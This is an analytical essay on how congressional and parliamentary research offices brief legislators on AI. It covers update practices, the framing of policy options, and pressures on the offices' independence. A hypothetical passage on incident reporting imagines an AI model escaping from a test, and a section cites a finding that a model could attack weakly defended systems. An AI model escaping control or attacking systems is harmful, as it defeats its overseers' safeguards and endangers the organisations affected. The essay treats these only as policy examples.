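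Removing the word "Potential" from the heading is a smaller matter, and CRS may only have wanted a shorter heading, since it also removed "Models". But the new heading is more confident, because "potential capabilities" are only things a model might be able to do. CRS made this change while leaving the sentence about benchmarks unchanged and adding mostly the company's own statements. An author who strengthens a heading in this way should be able to point to the test that justifies it.

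Revisions can also present a reported claim as an established fact. In May, CRS wrote that the Pentagon had "reportedly" agreed to use other companies' AI on its classified systems. In October, it wrote that the Pentagon had "agreed". This change is proper if CRS had confirmed the agreement in the meantime, but the reader can't tell, because CRS dates each update without listing what it changed.

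Readers can see what changed in a briefing by comparing its versions. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives access on its website to every version published since 2018, as the law requires, according to a library catalogue's record for its *Cyber and artificial intelligence provisions*. Few members have time to compare two versions, so a two-line list of changes at the top of the briefing would help them more.

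### To revise or not to revise

POST doesn't normally update its publications, though it may when it has the resources. It warns readers of this in its briefings, including *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an introduction to the subject. The House of Commons Library, by contrast, frequently updates its briefings, and its authors and Director of Research decide when.

POST's rule follows from the size of the office, though it looks odd for a subject that changes every month. If POST kept the 30 or so major briefings it produces each year current for three years, its eight researchers would have about 90 to maintain and would write almost nothing new.

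The rule also makes the date on a POST briefing easy to interpret. Everything in the 2023 introduction is from 2023 or earlier, so readers know not to rely on its claims about the best models. The Lords Library cited it two years later for basic facts such as the definition of AI, which were still accurate.

The date on a Commons Library briefing is the date of its last significant amendment. Fixing a typing error doesn't change the date, but rewriting one section does, so a briefing dated last week could contain a paragraph that nobody has looked at for two years. The CRS briefing on Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale, as it was dated October 2026 but its test evidence was from 2025.

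An office can get most of the benefit of both rules by dating individual claims. In a briefing on investment in AI, the Congressional Research Service (2026) writes that "as of July 2026, AI had not reached its projected long-term capacity". The date is a good idea, but the claim is too vague to check later, because CRS doesn't explain there whose projection it means or how anyone would know that AI had reached it. If the claim were "as of July 2026, no model had passed this test", a reader in December would know exactly what to look up.

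Grouping the facts that will soon go out of date would also help. Almost everything in a briefing on AI agents can stand for years, including what an agent is and which laws apply to it. The newest models and their scores might take up six lines. If the author put those lines in a separately dated box, an office as small as POST could replace the box twice a year without revising the rest.

### What CRS covers

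An office that kept a separate, regularly updated page on what frontier models can do would not need a box of this kind. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) doesn't appear to publish one. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its main publications and videos on AI. The list grew from 46 entries in April to 75 on 20 November, so CRS was certainly paying attention to the subject.

The growth was uneven, though. Entries on AI infrastructure rose from three to ten, and eight of those ten are about data centres, including their electricity and water and whether Congress can regulate them. Entries on defence rose from seven to 12. The section on generative AI had the same seven entries in the April and November editions.

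Judging by the titles, the documents that come closest to describing what frontier models can do are the briefings on AI agents and cyber attacks and on AI and biosecurity, and CRS's explanation of the executive order on frontier AI. Each covers one danger or one policy. CRS's regular updates instead cover what Congress and the agencies are doing about AI. This fits its job and is much easier than tracking what models can do, because a bill has a number and a date, and nobody disputes whether a committee has passed it.

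The catalogue is limited as evidence because CRS describes it as a selection and leaves out publications that mention AI only briefly. It also omits confidential memoranda, so a committee may be getting monthly updates on AI capability that nobody outside CRS and the committee knows about.

### British briefings on AI

The House of Commons Library covers AI regulation and AI safety in separate briefings. *AI regulation in the UK* (Rough, 2026) introduces the technology, sets out the policies of successive governments, and then gives commentary from people outside government. It refers readers to the other briefing for AI safety. Rough published hers on 31 March 2026, and the Library still listed both that autumn. Separate briefings are convenient for a member with a narrow question, but someone deciding whether to regulate AI probably needs to know how dangerous it is, and will have to read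 both.

POST's publications in this period include a December 2025 POSTnote on AI and employment and a shorter briefing on AI and cyber resilience. Cyber resilience is an organisation's ability to keep working and protect its data when someone attacks its computers. The briefing refers to the progress of a cyber security bill in May 2026, so POST finished it that month or later.

POST starts by explaining why the subject matters. In 2025 the government's National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 incidents as nationally significant, out of 429 it had identified. In 2024 an attack on one health service supplier led hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. POST then lists ways AI might help defenders, such as by spotting unusual activity on a network, before turning to the difficulties. One difficulty is that about 28 percent of the public sector's computer systems in 2024 were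 old and at high risk of attack.

The passage on frontier AI is short and well made. POST reports the cyber security centre's judgement that AI will almost certainly make some kinds of intrusion more effective. It then gives the AI Security Institute's finding from April 2026 that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. POST keeps the adjectives, which matter most because without them a member might think the model could break into a bank. POST adds that the finding prompted two government departments to write an open letter to business leaders, which shows that ministers took it seriously without recommending a response.

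More than twice as much of the briefing is about "edge AI", which runs on a phone or laptop instead of a distant server. POST thanks nine outside people, two of whom work at the National Edge AI Hub, a research centre. This may be a coincidence, or edge AI may deserve the space, but the choice of experts can greatly affect a briefing even when every sentence in it is accurate. None of the nine works for an AI company, so no developer could shape the text, but the author also had nobody to ask about models that weren't yet public.

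POST uses the AI Security Institute's current name in one place but elsewhere calls it the AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in 2025. The inconsistency won't change any member's vote, but it is the same kind of error as the wrong date in the CRS briefing, and professional reviewers missed both.

POST ends its briefing with the government's approach to regulating AI and leaves out recommendations and questions. That avoids leading questions, but no criticism follows the government's policy. POST could have added the main objections there, attributing each to a named source.

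### Using AI to write about AI

POST and the Commons Library let staff use AI for tasks such as refining drafts. Under a shared statement, human staff still write and peer-review every publication and decide when to update it, and the two offices accept full responsibility for what they publish.

The statement includes no promise that a briefing will mention whether its author used AI, whereas GAO's rules require disclosure. Disclosure matters more for a briefing on AI than for one on flood defences, because readers may want to know whether the author used a company's product to write about that company.

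Using AI to refine a draft could introduce errors that are hard to spot. For example, an author might write, "Anthropic states that its model can find flaws in most browsers," and ask an AI tool to make the text crisper. The tool might return, "The model can find flaws in most browsers," which presents the company's claim as the office's finding. An author who uses such a tool should therefore compare the two drafts and look for every "states", "claims" and "reportedly" that has been removed.

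## Setting out policy options without choosing one

Some offices end a briefing not only with questions but also with possible answers, listing the expected effects and drawbacks of each. This is about as close as an office can get to advice without giving it. The American office that made the format famous often gave advice without meaning to.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the now-defunct Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. OTA's job was to write comprehensive reports on the pros and cons of policy options, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. A full report took about two years and usually had one part analyzing the problem and another setting out goals and options for Congress.

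The R Street Institute's *Technology assessment* gives the usual explanation for the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) restraint, that recommendations involve value judgements and political considerations best left to Congress. Many of OTA's own staff believed that the law forbade recommendations. Five of them checked and published their findings internally as *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). They found no ban in the 1972 act and no written policy from the board or the director. They also read 18 OTA reports, two from each of the agency's programmes, and found explicit or implicit recommendations among the options in seven.

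Most of the congressional staff interviewed thought it was risky for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to recommend anything. But many also said that the evidence would occasionally favour one way of reaching a stated goal so heavily that OTA might be obliged to report it. The five interviewers called such a statement an "empirically based policy prescription". It had to rest on data and analysis in the report and depend little on the reader's values. The interviewers used "recommendation" for a preference that OTA's staff had not explained.

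This is again the problem of sentences that begin with "if", and OTA's test partly addresses it. "If Congress wants comparable figures on AI's electricity use, companies will have to measure it the same way" would probably pass. "Congress should make companies publish their electricity use" would not, because it assumes the figures are worth the effort. The five found well-supported prescriptions in three of the 18 reports, but they also found that colleagues disagreed widely about which statements were prescriptions and which were preferences, so the test did not settle much in practice.

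About eight of the 18 reports also had little or no analysis of their options' costs, effectiveness or possible side effects. Options most often came from staff brainstorming or from the project director "sitting and thinking". Congressional staff told the team that OTA might as well leave options out if it didn't analyse their costs and benefits. A list without analysis is also easier to slant, because readers can judge the options only by their wording and order.

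One outside expert complained that OTA typically offered options for more federal intervention and neglected markets and the states. The five did not investigate how fair the complaint was, but only a few of the 18 reports included an option for less federal intervention. They thought reports for a federal legislature might reasonably favor federal action, but warned that this could still look ideological.

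### GAO's two roles

The R Street Institute criticised GAO's technology assessments for not offering a menu of policy options, as OTA's had. In its 2019 plan for a larger science team, GAO said it would develop policy options for members of Congress and set separate standards for assessments and audits. GAO says it studied reports by OTA and CRS and invited comments from experts and the public before settling its method in the *Technology Assessment Design Handbook*.

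A GAO team may begin with a policy objective, which states what the options are meant to achieve. It then drafts a list of options from published research and early conversations with experts, groups similar ones and drops any that fall outside the study's scope. It chooses criteria for comparing them, such as cost, legal implications, effects on different groups and unintended consequences. Outside specialists can review the draft. The finished assessment gives the opportunities and considerations for each option but no overall ranking.

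GAO tells teams to word the objective so that it doesn't favour a single course of action, which is difficult. In its assessment of 5G mobile networks, the objective was to achieve the "expected capabilities and uses of 5G networks in the United States". This leaves open how to build the networks but assumes that they are worth the money, which a member of Congress might doubt.

GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) responds to a request from Members for an assessment of generative AI's effects, particularly its risks. It offers six policy options, three on the environment and three on people, and the first option in each group is "Maintain status quo".

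One of the environmental options is "Improve data collection and reporting". GAO says developers could, for example, provide model details and report their energy use, carbon emissions and water use. The benefit is that policymakers could identify which environmental effects to address. GAO also gives two difficulties. Companies may consider the information proprietary, and it could be hard to separate the electricity and water used by generative AI from that used by other computing.

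The wording is careful, but "could" doesn't specify who would get the developers to do this. GAO reports that companies generally don't disclose these details, so a member will naturally ask whether the law should require them to. The six options in GAO's summary table rely on encouragement, voluntary sharing and standards that industry could help write. None would create a legal duty to disclose or repeal an existing rule. GAO says in its handbook that its lists may not be exhaustive, but a busy member may still treat the list as the full range of choices.

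GAO writes very differently as an auditor. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned. For example, officials at the federal disaster agency discovered that a model for assessing damage from aerial images did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They told the supplier but didn't document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

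GAO made one recommendation to each agency. The first begins "The Secretary of Defense should ensure" and names the official who has to change the department's policies.

| | Policy option, April 2025 | Recommendation, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Data on AI's environmental effects | Lessons from buying AI |
| Who would act | Policymakers in general, including Congress, agencies, states, researchers and industry | A named official at each of four agencies |
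| Main verb | "could" | "should" |
| Alternatives | Two, including no change | None |
| Response | At policymakers' discretion | All four agencies agreed |

GAO could recommend action on purchasing without choosing the goal, because the White House budget office had already told agencies to share what they knew about buying AI. GAO found that the four agencies weren't ready to do so. No such instruction settles how much water AI companies may use, or how much the public needs to know about it. An office that recommended a limit on water use would have to weigh cheaper AI against saving water on members' behalf.

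Readers sometimes mistake policy options for recommendations. GAO's *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options* (2026), published in May, sets out a method for comparing countries' strength in AI. The method's last step is to develop policy options, which the trade publication CDO Magazine reported as "policy recommendations".

The framework's options all serve one goal, American competitiveness, because four senators had asked GAO how to measure it. They are of little use to a member who would rather slow AI down. But GAO states the goal in the title, so readers can tell that the options don't cover everything Congress might want. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* proposes that GAO write a regular series modelled on the Congressional Budget Office's "Options for Reducing the Deficit", whose title also states its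 goal.

### Who signs the list in Europe

STOA in the European Parliament and TAB in Germany also present options, while OPECST, made up of French politicians, makes recommendations. Suppose all three found that AI companies published too little about their electricity use to allow comparisons. These invented sentences show how each might finish:

- **STOA:** "Parliament could ask the Commission to propose a reporting duty, or could support a voluntary code."
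- **TAB:** "One option for action is a reporting duty. Another is to wait for an industry standard."
- **OPECST:** "We recommend that the law require companies to report their electricity use."

OPECST, TAB and STOA could all present the same evidence. But OPECST's members have to defend what they write to voters, and they can negotiate the wording with colleagues from other parties until enough of them will sign. A researcher at the institute that runs TAB has no mandate to negotiate in this way. A member of the European Parliament can use the evidence in an outside researcher's STOA study and disown its policy options.

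Politicians still influence the options at STOA and TAB because they choose the subjects. If a committee commissions a study on how to speed up the use of AI in hospitals, it will get several ways to do so. Even if the researchers treat every option fairly, the study will lean toward the committee's goal. The researchers can at least include the option of letting hospitals adopt AI at their own pace.

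### How a list can lean

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body, studied how to improve scientific support for Congress. According to GAO, it considered three options: strengthening Congress's existing offices, creating a new agency, or strengthening the existing offices and adding an advisory office. The academy recommended the third.

The recommended option would probably have been the favourite anyway, because it offers everything in the first option and a bit more, and sounds less drastic than a new agency. The academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's technology assessments since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Supporters of OTA might dislike that reason, but they could read it and dispute it.

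An office that never recommends anything can do the same thing less openly. Imagine a country where AI companies report serious incidents, such as a model escaping from a test, only if they choose to. A committee asks how the law should treat these incidents. An author who privately wants companies to report them in confidence to a regulator might offer this list:

1. Do nothing.
2. Require companies to report serious incidents promptly to an expert regulator, which would protect trade secrets and spot dangerous patterns early.
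3. Require companies to publish full technical details of every incident within 24 hours, even if this helps attackers.

The author has recommended nothing, but nearly every reader will pick the second option, which is listed with two benefits and no drawbacks. The first option, "Do nothing", sounds like neglect, though it means keeping a voluntary system that may be working. The third is a version of public reporting that few campaigners for openness would defend, and including it makes the author's favourite, in the middle, look like a compromise. People offered three sizes of coffee often take the medium, and a café can change which size is the medium by adding a much larger one.

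### Repairing the list

The office should first write down how it chose the options. It might include any proposal that comes from a party, a public body or an established expert group, deals with incidents after they happen, and is within the legislature's power to enact. This rule would replace the 24-hour demand with a form of public reporting that one of these groups has proposed. It would exclude licences for AI developers, because a licence controls what a company may do before an incident. The office should mention that exclusion in the briefing. GAO similarly asks its teams to document what they leave out of scope.

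The office also has to describe what would happen without a new law. Suppose 20 serious incidents occur each year and companies reported 8 of them last year. The office expects 12 reports next year as more firms join the voluntary scheme, or 18 if reporting becomes compulsory. Compulsory reporting would then add 10 reports compared with last year, but only 6 compared with next year under the voluntary scheme. The second comparison is the right one because members are choosing between two futures. In practice nobody would know how many incidents occur, so the briefing should give a range.

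GAO presented the status quo well in one half of its assessment of generative AI. For environmental effects, it explained that the status quo includes continued improvements in hardware and algorithms, which might solve some problems without additional resources. For effects on people, GAO noted in its summary table that policymakers are already taking action and that this may not be enough, but it listed no advantage of leaving things as they are. It could have mentioned that agencies would have time to finish policies they had only partly carried out.

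The corrected list might look like this:

| Option | Main benefit | Main drawback | Least certain point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty: companies continue to report voluntarily | Companies avoid new costs and can adapt each report to the incident | A company can stay silent about an incident that embarrasses it | Whether voluntary reporting will keep growing |
| Confidential duty: companies report to a regulator within 15 days | The regulator can compare incidents and warn other companies | Members and the public have to trust the regulator to act | How narrowly companies will read the word "serious" |
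| Public duty: companies publish a report within 15 days, but may delay details of unrepaired flaws | Researchers, customers and members can examine what happened | Companies may investigate less thoroughly so that they have less to publish | How often companies will use the delay |

The options are listed from the smallest change in the law to the largest, and the office should tell readers so. Some option has to come first, but readers can then see that the order follows a rule. An option's name can also favor it. GAO's "Improve data collection" and "Encourage innovation" are hard to oppose because the wording implies a benefit. "Ask companies to report their energy use" would describe the action and let readers decide whether it was an improvement.

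An office can treat options equally while being more confident about the effects of one than another. If ten countries had tried a confidential duty and none had tried a public one, describing the effects of both with the same certainty would mislead members. The office should ask the same questions about each option and report that the answers for one are better supported. In its competitiveness framework, GAO tells analysts to state the assumptions, limitations and level of uncertainty for every option, which allows for this difference.

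### Why the office should not add up the scores

A member might reasonably ask which option comes out best overall. The office could score each from 1 to 5 on how much the regulator learns, how much the public learns and how little it costs companies. These scores are invented:

| Option | Regulator learns | Public learns | Low cost to companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
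| Confidential duty | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Public duty | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

If all three columns count equally, the two duties tie, with the voluntary system just behind. If a member counts the regulator's knowledge double, the confidential duty comes first with 15, ahead of the public duty with 14 and the voluntary system with 11. If she counts the public's knowledge double, the public duty comes first with 15, ahead of the confidential duty with 12 and the voluntary system with 11. If she counts low cost double, the voluntary system comes first with 14, ahead of the confidential duty with 13 and the public duty with 11.

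Every option can therefore rank first, depending on the weights, even though the scores haven't changed. An office that published only the totals would be choosing the weights, and therefore the top-ranked option. This is a good reason for GAO's refusal to rank options. The office could still publish the scores in each column, if it had evidence for them, and let members apply their own weights.

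### Choosing reviewers who disagree

Outside review can catch a slanted list of options, but it did not catch every lapse at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Many outside reviewers with varied backgrounds read each OTA report over several rounds. The five staff members still found what they considered problematic lapses of objectivity, major or minor, in seven of their 18 reports. In one, the arguments were so one-sided that readers could have accused OTA of outright advocacy. Another discussed how to carry out a policy without explaining why the policy was worth having. The team suspected that some omissions came from blind spots in the values or beliefs of both analysts and reviewers.

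Adding more reviewers won't fix a blind spot they all share, so the office could send the draft list on incidents to one supporter of each option and ask, "Is this the version you would vote for?" A campaigner for openness would have rejected the 24-hour rule. Someone who opposes new duties would have objected to "Do nothing", and might have suggested legal protection for companies that report voluntarily. If an established group has proposed that protection, it meets the office's selection rule, and the office would have to add it as a fourth row.

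Supporters shouldn't be able to edit each other's rows, and someone has to settle their complaints. The OTA team proposed a standing panel of senior staff whom the director could consult when colleagues disagreed about a report's objectivity. The panel would have read only the disputed reports, which would have limited the extra work. POST is so small that it would struggle to fill a panel with people who hadn't worked on the briefing, but it could ask colleagues at the Commons Library.

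Some members will still find their preferred option missing. The office can invite them to request it. It can then analyse the option under the same headings and add it to the published table with the date.

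## Independence, staffing and political pressure

A careful finding can still displease a company or a party. Whether the finding stands depends on who appoints the office's head, who controls its budget and who can change its reports. The office also needs staff who know enough about AI to defend what they wrote.

### What protects each office

| Protection | CRS | GAO | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
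| Choice of head | The Librarian of Congress appoints the director | The president nominates and the Senate confirms, for 15 years | The Commons administration manages the office |
| Cross-party body | A joint committee, which the Librarian must consult about the director | A commission of ten congressional leaders, which recommends candidates | A board of members from both Houses, which advises on topics |
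| Money | Congress, through the Library's budget | Congress | The two Houses |
| Control of the text | CRS managers | GAO | The authors and the head of POST |
| Confidentiality | Covers requests and memoranda | Limited, since most reports are public | Covers answers to members |

CRS depends heavily on the Librarian of Congress. Section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code requires the Librarian to choose staff for their fitness and ignore their politics, but it gives the director no fixed term. The Librarian also approves CRS's budget estimates. Before 1985, the Librarian only had to pass them on.

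The comptroller general, who heads GAO, has much stronger protection. The term is 15 years, longer than any president can serve, and only Congress can remove the comptroller general before it ends. But these protections also make a bad appointment very hard to undo.

POST's board is cross-party, so no large party can complain that it had no say over topics. The board doesn't control the content of briefings. POST's main weakness is its small size, since two departures would remove a quarter of its eight researchers.

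Confidentiality lets a legislator ask a basic question about AI without embarrassment. It can also hide the names of people who press an office to change its work, as happened at the Congressional Research Service in 2012.

### The Hungerford report

On 14 September 2012, CRS gave Congress a report in which Thomas Hungerford, a specialist in public finance, found no correlation between top tax rates since 1945 and economic growth. A presidential election was less than eight weeks away, and Republicans were arguing that lower top rates help the economy grow.

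Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* describes two Republican aides' objections to the CRS report. Jeff Wrase, chief economist to Senator Orrin Hatch, wrote that he expected its conclusions, given the "preferences and tendencies" of CRS work on tax. He said Hatch was not entirely comfortable relying on it, especially where it seemed to differ from the conclusions of Congress's official tax and budget estimators.

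Jon Lieber, an aide to the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, complained to a senior CRS official that the paper's method was unsound and that partisans were misusing the results, citing a *Washington Post* column as an example. In his view, the paper was so flawed that "a retraction should be considered". A CRS official then told a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." CRS withdrew it on 28 September, two weeks after releasing it.

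Lieber's complaint about the method may have had some merit. Wars, recessions and new technology also affected growth over those decades, so a tax cut could have helped the economy without producing a visible correlation. A report can deal with this by explaining what its method would miss. His complaint about misuse is much weaker, because a columnist's use of a finding doesn't make the finding wrong.

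McConnell's spokesman denied that anyone had demanded the withdrawal. Mary Mazanec, then director of CRS, told a Democratic congressman that the service had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction" of a member or an aide. Her wording leaves open whether pressure was one reason among several. She would not say whether any office had asked for the withdrawal, because CRS keeps its dealings with members confidential.

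The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Comments on the “Withdrawal” of a CRS Report* accepted that Republicans were entitled to dispute the work, but argued that CRS should have revised the report if the critics were right and explained itself if they were wrong. It also pointed out that the withdrawal had backfired. CRS had removed the report only from a website for Congress, and the *New York Times* and others had posted copies, so the public could read it more easily than most CRS reports. The *Wall Street Journal* took the other side, writing that Congress didn't need a research service "that acts like an arm of the Democratic Party".

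CRS reissued the report in mid-December. *CRS Works on Its Word Choice* (Clark, 2012) reports that the service said it had added "more extensive documentation and explanation of the methodology". A spokeswoman also mentioned word choice, properly qualified claims and balanced tone. First Branch Forecast says CRS left the conclusions intact but inserted weaker language. Many Democrats said the new version vindicated their position in that winter's tax negotiations.

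The report benefited from better documentation, which CRS could have prepared while the first version stayed up. Instead, members lost official access to the report for about eleven weeks, including the election, and CRS then kept the same conclusions.

An eleven-week withdrawal would do more damage to a briefing on frontier AI. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about half before the briefing returned, leaving it out of date. A company that disliked a finding would have got rid of it when it mattered without having to show that it was wrong. An office could prevent this by leaving the briefing up with a dated note of the objection and promising a reply within, say, ten working days. CRS now publishes its reports along with earlier versions, which should at least make a quiet withdrawal harder.

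### Quieter pressure

Complaints don't always succeed. In January 2006, CRS analysts concluded that Congress was unlikely to have authorised the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* relays former analyst Richard Grimmett's account that the conclusion left the chairman of an intelligence committee "extremely upset". CRS did not discipline the analysts and considered their work exemplary.

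Another analyst fared worse that year, after he accurately described his report on whistleblowers to a journalist and a committee chair objected. According to First Branch Forecast, the director apparently told him to apologise to his manager or lose his job, and he ended up working elsewhere in the Library. In 2009, CRS fired Morris Davis, a division chief and former military prosecutor, after he criticised the government's policy on detainees in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Library's lawyer argued that staff must avoid conduct that undermines the appearance of objectivity. Grimmett replied that nobody can analyse a contested policy without risking controversy.

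CRS has a stronger case against an opinion article than against an accurate answer to a reporter. But an AI analyst who heard about both incidents might well decide to avoid journalists, and perhaps to avoid conclusions too. In 2019 the staff union told Congress that authors were scaling back ambitious work without being told to, because they expected managers to object. This kind of pressure is the hardest to detect because it leaves no written record. For example, an analyst might leave out a sentence about a company's faulty safety test because her last dispute took a month.

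Companies can apply pressure as well. The New Republic's *Russell Vought’s Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years* traces GAO's bland prose to a 1965 congressional hearing, which a committee chairman called after government contractors complained. Witnesses objected to terms such as "overcharge" and "unnecessary costs". AI companies are now government contractors too, and they could object to "unsafe" in the same way. GAO should listen if the word goes beyond the evidence, but it should still use "overcharge" when a contractor charges too much.

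### The end of the Office of Technology Assessment

The harshest thing Congress can do to a support office is end its funding. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, they started with the legislature, cutting the staff of GAO and CRS by more than 20 percent each and ending OTA's funding.

Those who cut OTA said they did so mainly to save money. OTA was also easy to cut because a report that takes two years will often come too late for the vote it was meant to inform. First Branch Forecast also describes a shift of power from committees, which relied on outside analysis, to the House leadership. It repeats anecdotes that Speaker Newt Gingrich considered abolishing CRS too, because he thought partisan think tanks could do its work.

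Congress closed OTA despite its good reputation. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office, cites a 1990 survey in which half of the congressional staff who responded called OTA very useful and none called it not useful. It also quotes a 1993 study by two think tanks that found members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, objected to the closure at the time. But many members who voted on the budget in 1995 were new to Congress and had little experience of OTA's work to weigh against the savings.

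In November 2001, after someone had posted anthrax to news organisations and a senator, members of Congress at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons. Research on anthrax can stay useful for eight years, but a report on the best AI models goes out of date much sooner. If Congress closed an office that monitored frontier AI, very little of its work would still be useful a few years later.

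### Reviving OTA or expanding GAO

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes its protections. A board of members from both parties would set priorities and approve major studies. It would have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of studies requested by each party's members. The director would report the totals every year, and the board would publish them.

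Counting requests by party would make favouritism easy to spot, but it wouldn't show whether the studies were fair. It could also delay urgent work. If one party asked for five studies of AI and the other for none, the board might hold some back to keep the numbers even. The bill partly avoids this problem by letting any member or committee ask for technical help without the board's approval and requiring a reply within 14 days.

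FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) specifies no funding and that the most recent request was for $6 million. GAO's budget request comes to about $283,000 per employee. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 21 people. Bills to revive OTA have failed since 2019, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

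Instead of creating a new office, Congress could keep building up GAO. GAO says it has substantially closed the gaps the National Academy of Public Administration identified in 2019. It published 32 technology assessments and 53 short technology summaries between 2019 and early 2025, and can answer some technical questions within 24 hours. This is GAO's assessment of itself, but its output is easy to verify and makes it harder to argue for a new office. The best remaining argument may be that a second office would give members somewhere else to go if one party stopped trusting GAO.

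In a March proposal to House appropriators, Wilson (2026) called for a support agency, C-TECH, to help Congress use AI in its own work. This could save members' staff a lot of time, but helping an office use a chatbot is a different job from judging what the newest models can do.

### The Library of Congress since May 2025

In May 2025, a White House official emailed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, to say that President Trump had dismissed her, about a year before her ten-year term was due to end. According to The Cinemaholic's *Carla Hayden*, the White House press secretary cited Hayden's pursuit of diversity policies and "inappropriate books in the library for children", and said the president was within his rights. Democrats condemned the dismissal. Hayden said she had no warning and that the email was so casual she wondered whether it was real.

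CRS has had some luck since Hayden's removal. The acting Librarian, Robert Newlen, began his career at CRS and once ran it on an interim basis, and First Branch Forecast calls him highly respected. The Library appointed Karen Donfried as director of CRS in 2024, and she was still in the job in mid-2026. No CRS report appears to have changed because of the removal, and CRS later published a briefing on the president's dispute with Anthropic.

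If a president can dismiss the Librarian and choose a successor, that successor can appoint a new CRS director and cut the CRS budget request. The statute would still guarantee "complete research independence", but a director who owed her job to the White House might interpret that guarantee narrowly. An analyst writing about the government's secret tests of AI models would have reason to worry about this pressure.

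The administration claims in court that it can remove Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, which, like CRS, is part of the Library of Congress. *2 House Democrats Say Trump Can't Fire Copyright Chief* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats have told the appeals court that only the Librarian can remove her. A ruling for the administration might encourage a president to try to dismiss the director of CRS without going through the Librarian, though that job differs enough from Perlmutter's that the ruling might not apply.

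### The dispute over GAO's next head

GAO has had an acting head, Orice Williams Brown, since December 2025. On 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office and a former Republican Senate aide, to lead the agency. GAO has found that the budget office broke the law on withholding money from programmes Congress had funded. *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports 12 such findings.

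The last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, got the job in 2010 after a year-long process in which Congress interviewed 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition. This time, Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally* (2026) reports, the Democrats on the ten-member commission said they had less than 24 hours to suggest names. The six Republicans sent the White House a list of three candidates.

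Dodaro and David Walker, another former head, argue that the law requires the commission to draw up its list jointly. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), an article on a conservative site, makes the opposing case, noting that the law gives the appointment to the president and doesn't explicitly require the parties to agree. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

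Ueland's boss, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist" and that its legal findings depend on which party holds the White House. Twelve findings against one administration can't show whether the second claim is true, because they could reflect either bias or an unusual number of violations. A fair test would compare how GAO treated similar actions under presidents of both parties.

Ueland told senators that he supports GAO's existence and would act in a nonpartisan way. He said he had deliberately not read its findings on the budget office, to avoid prejudging them. Democrats replied that his own office had refused to cooperate with GAO's audits. On 1 December, a Senate committee advanced his nomination eight to seven, along party lines. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) reports that his assurances won over one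 Republican critic. Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026) reports that another, Thom Tillis, is preventing the Senate from confirming him in a batch with other nominees. Republicans have only until January to confirm him before Democrats take control of the Senate.

GAO's new head will affect what Congress learns about frontier AI. Requests and legal duties take up nearly all of GAO's resources, so the head can't ignore a subject that committees care about. But the head can decide how many people to assign, when they start, and whether to sue an agency that refuses to hand over records. The power to sue could matter a great deal for the classified benchmarking process under Executive Order 14409. Using it takes some courage, and GAO has not sued over the withheld money even under Dodaro and Brown.

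Trust in GAO could suffer even if Ueland were scrupulously fair. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes a letter in which 540 former employees warned that if one side regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". If GAO reported next year that the government's AI tests were working well, many Democrats would suspect Ueland of protecting the president, and the auditors who did the work could do little about it.

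### Budgets and staff

GAO avoided a proposed 40 percent cut in fiscal 2026, but almost 200 people left. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that Brown told House appropriators the departures had hit the information technology group particularly hard and could delay the start of new studies. She asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, 5.9 percent more than the year before. MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget* reports that staff numbers would still fall by 4.2 percent.

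CRS asked for a recurring $1.6 million to pay for better AI models and five data scientists and AI developers, and the Library asked for $5.4 million for a secure AI platform. The money would mostly help staff work faster. CRS has 12 people summarising bills, and members had introduced more than 14,000 bills by May 2026, or nearly 1,200 for each summariser. Software that took over some of this work could free people for harder questions, but the request doesn't include an analyst to study frontier AI.

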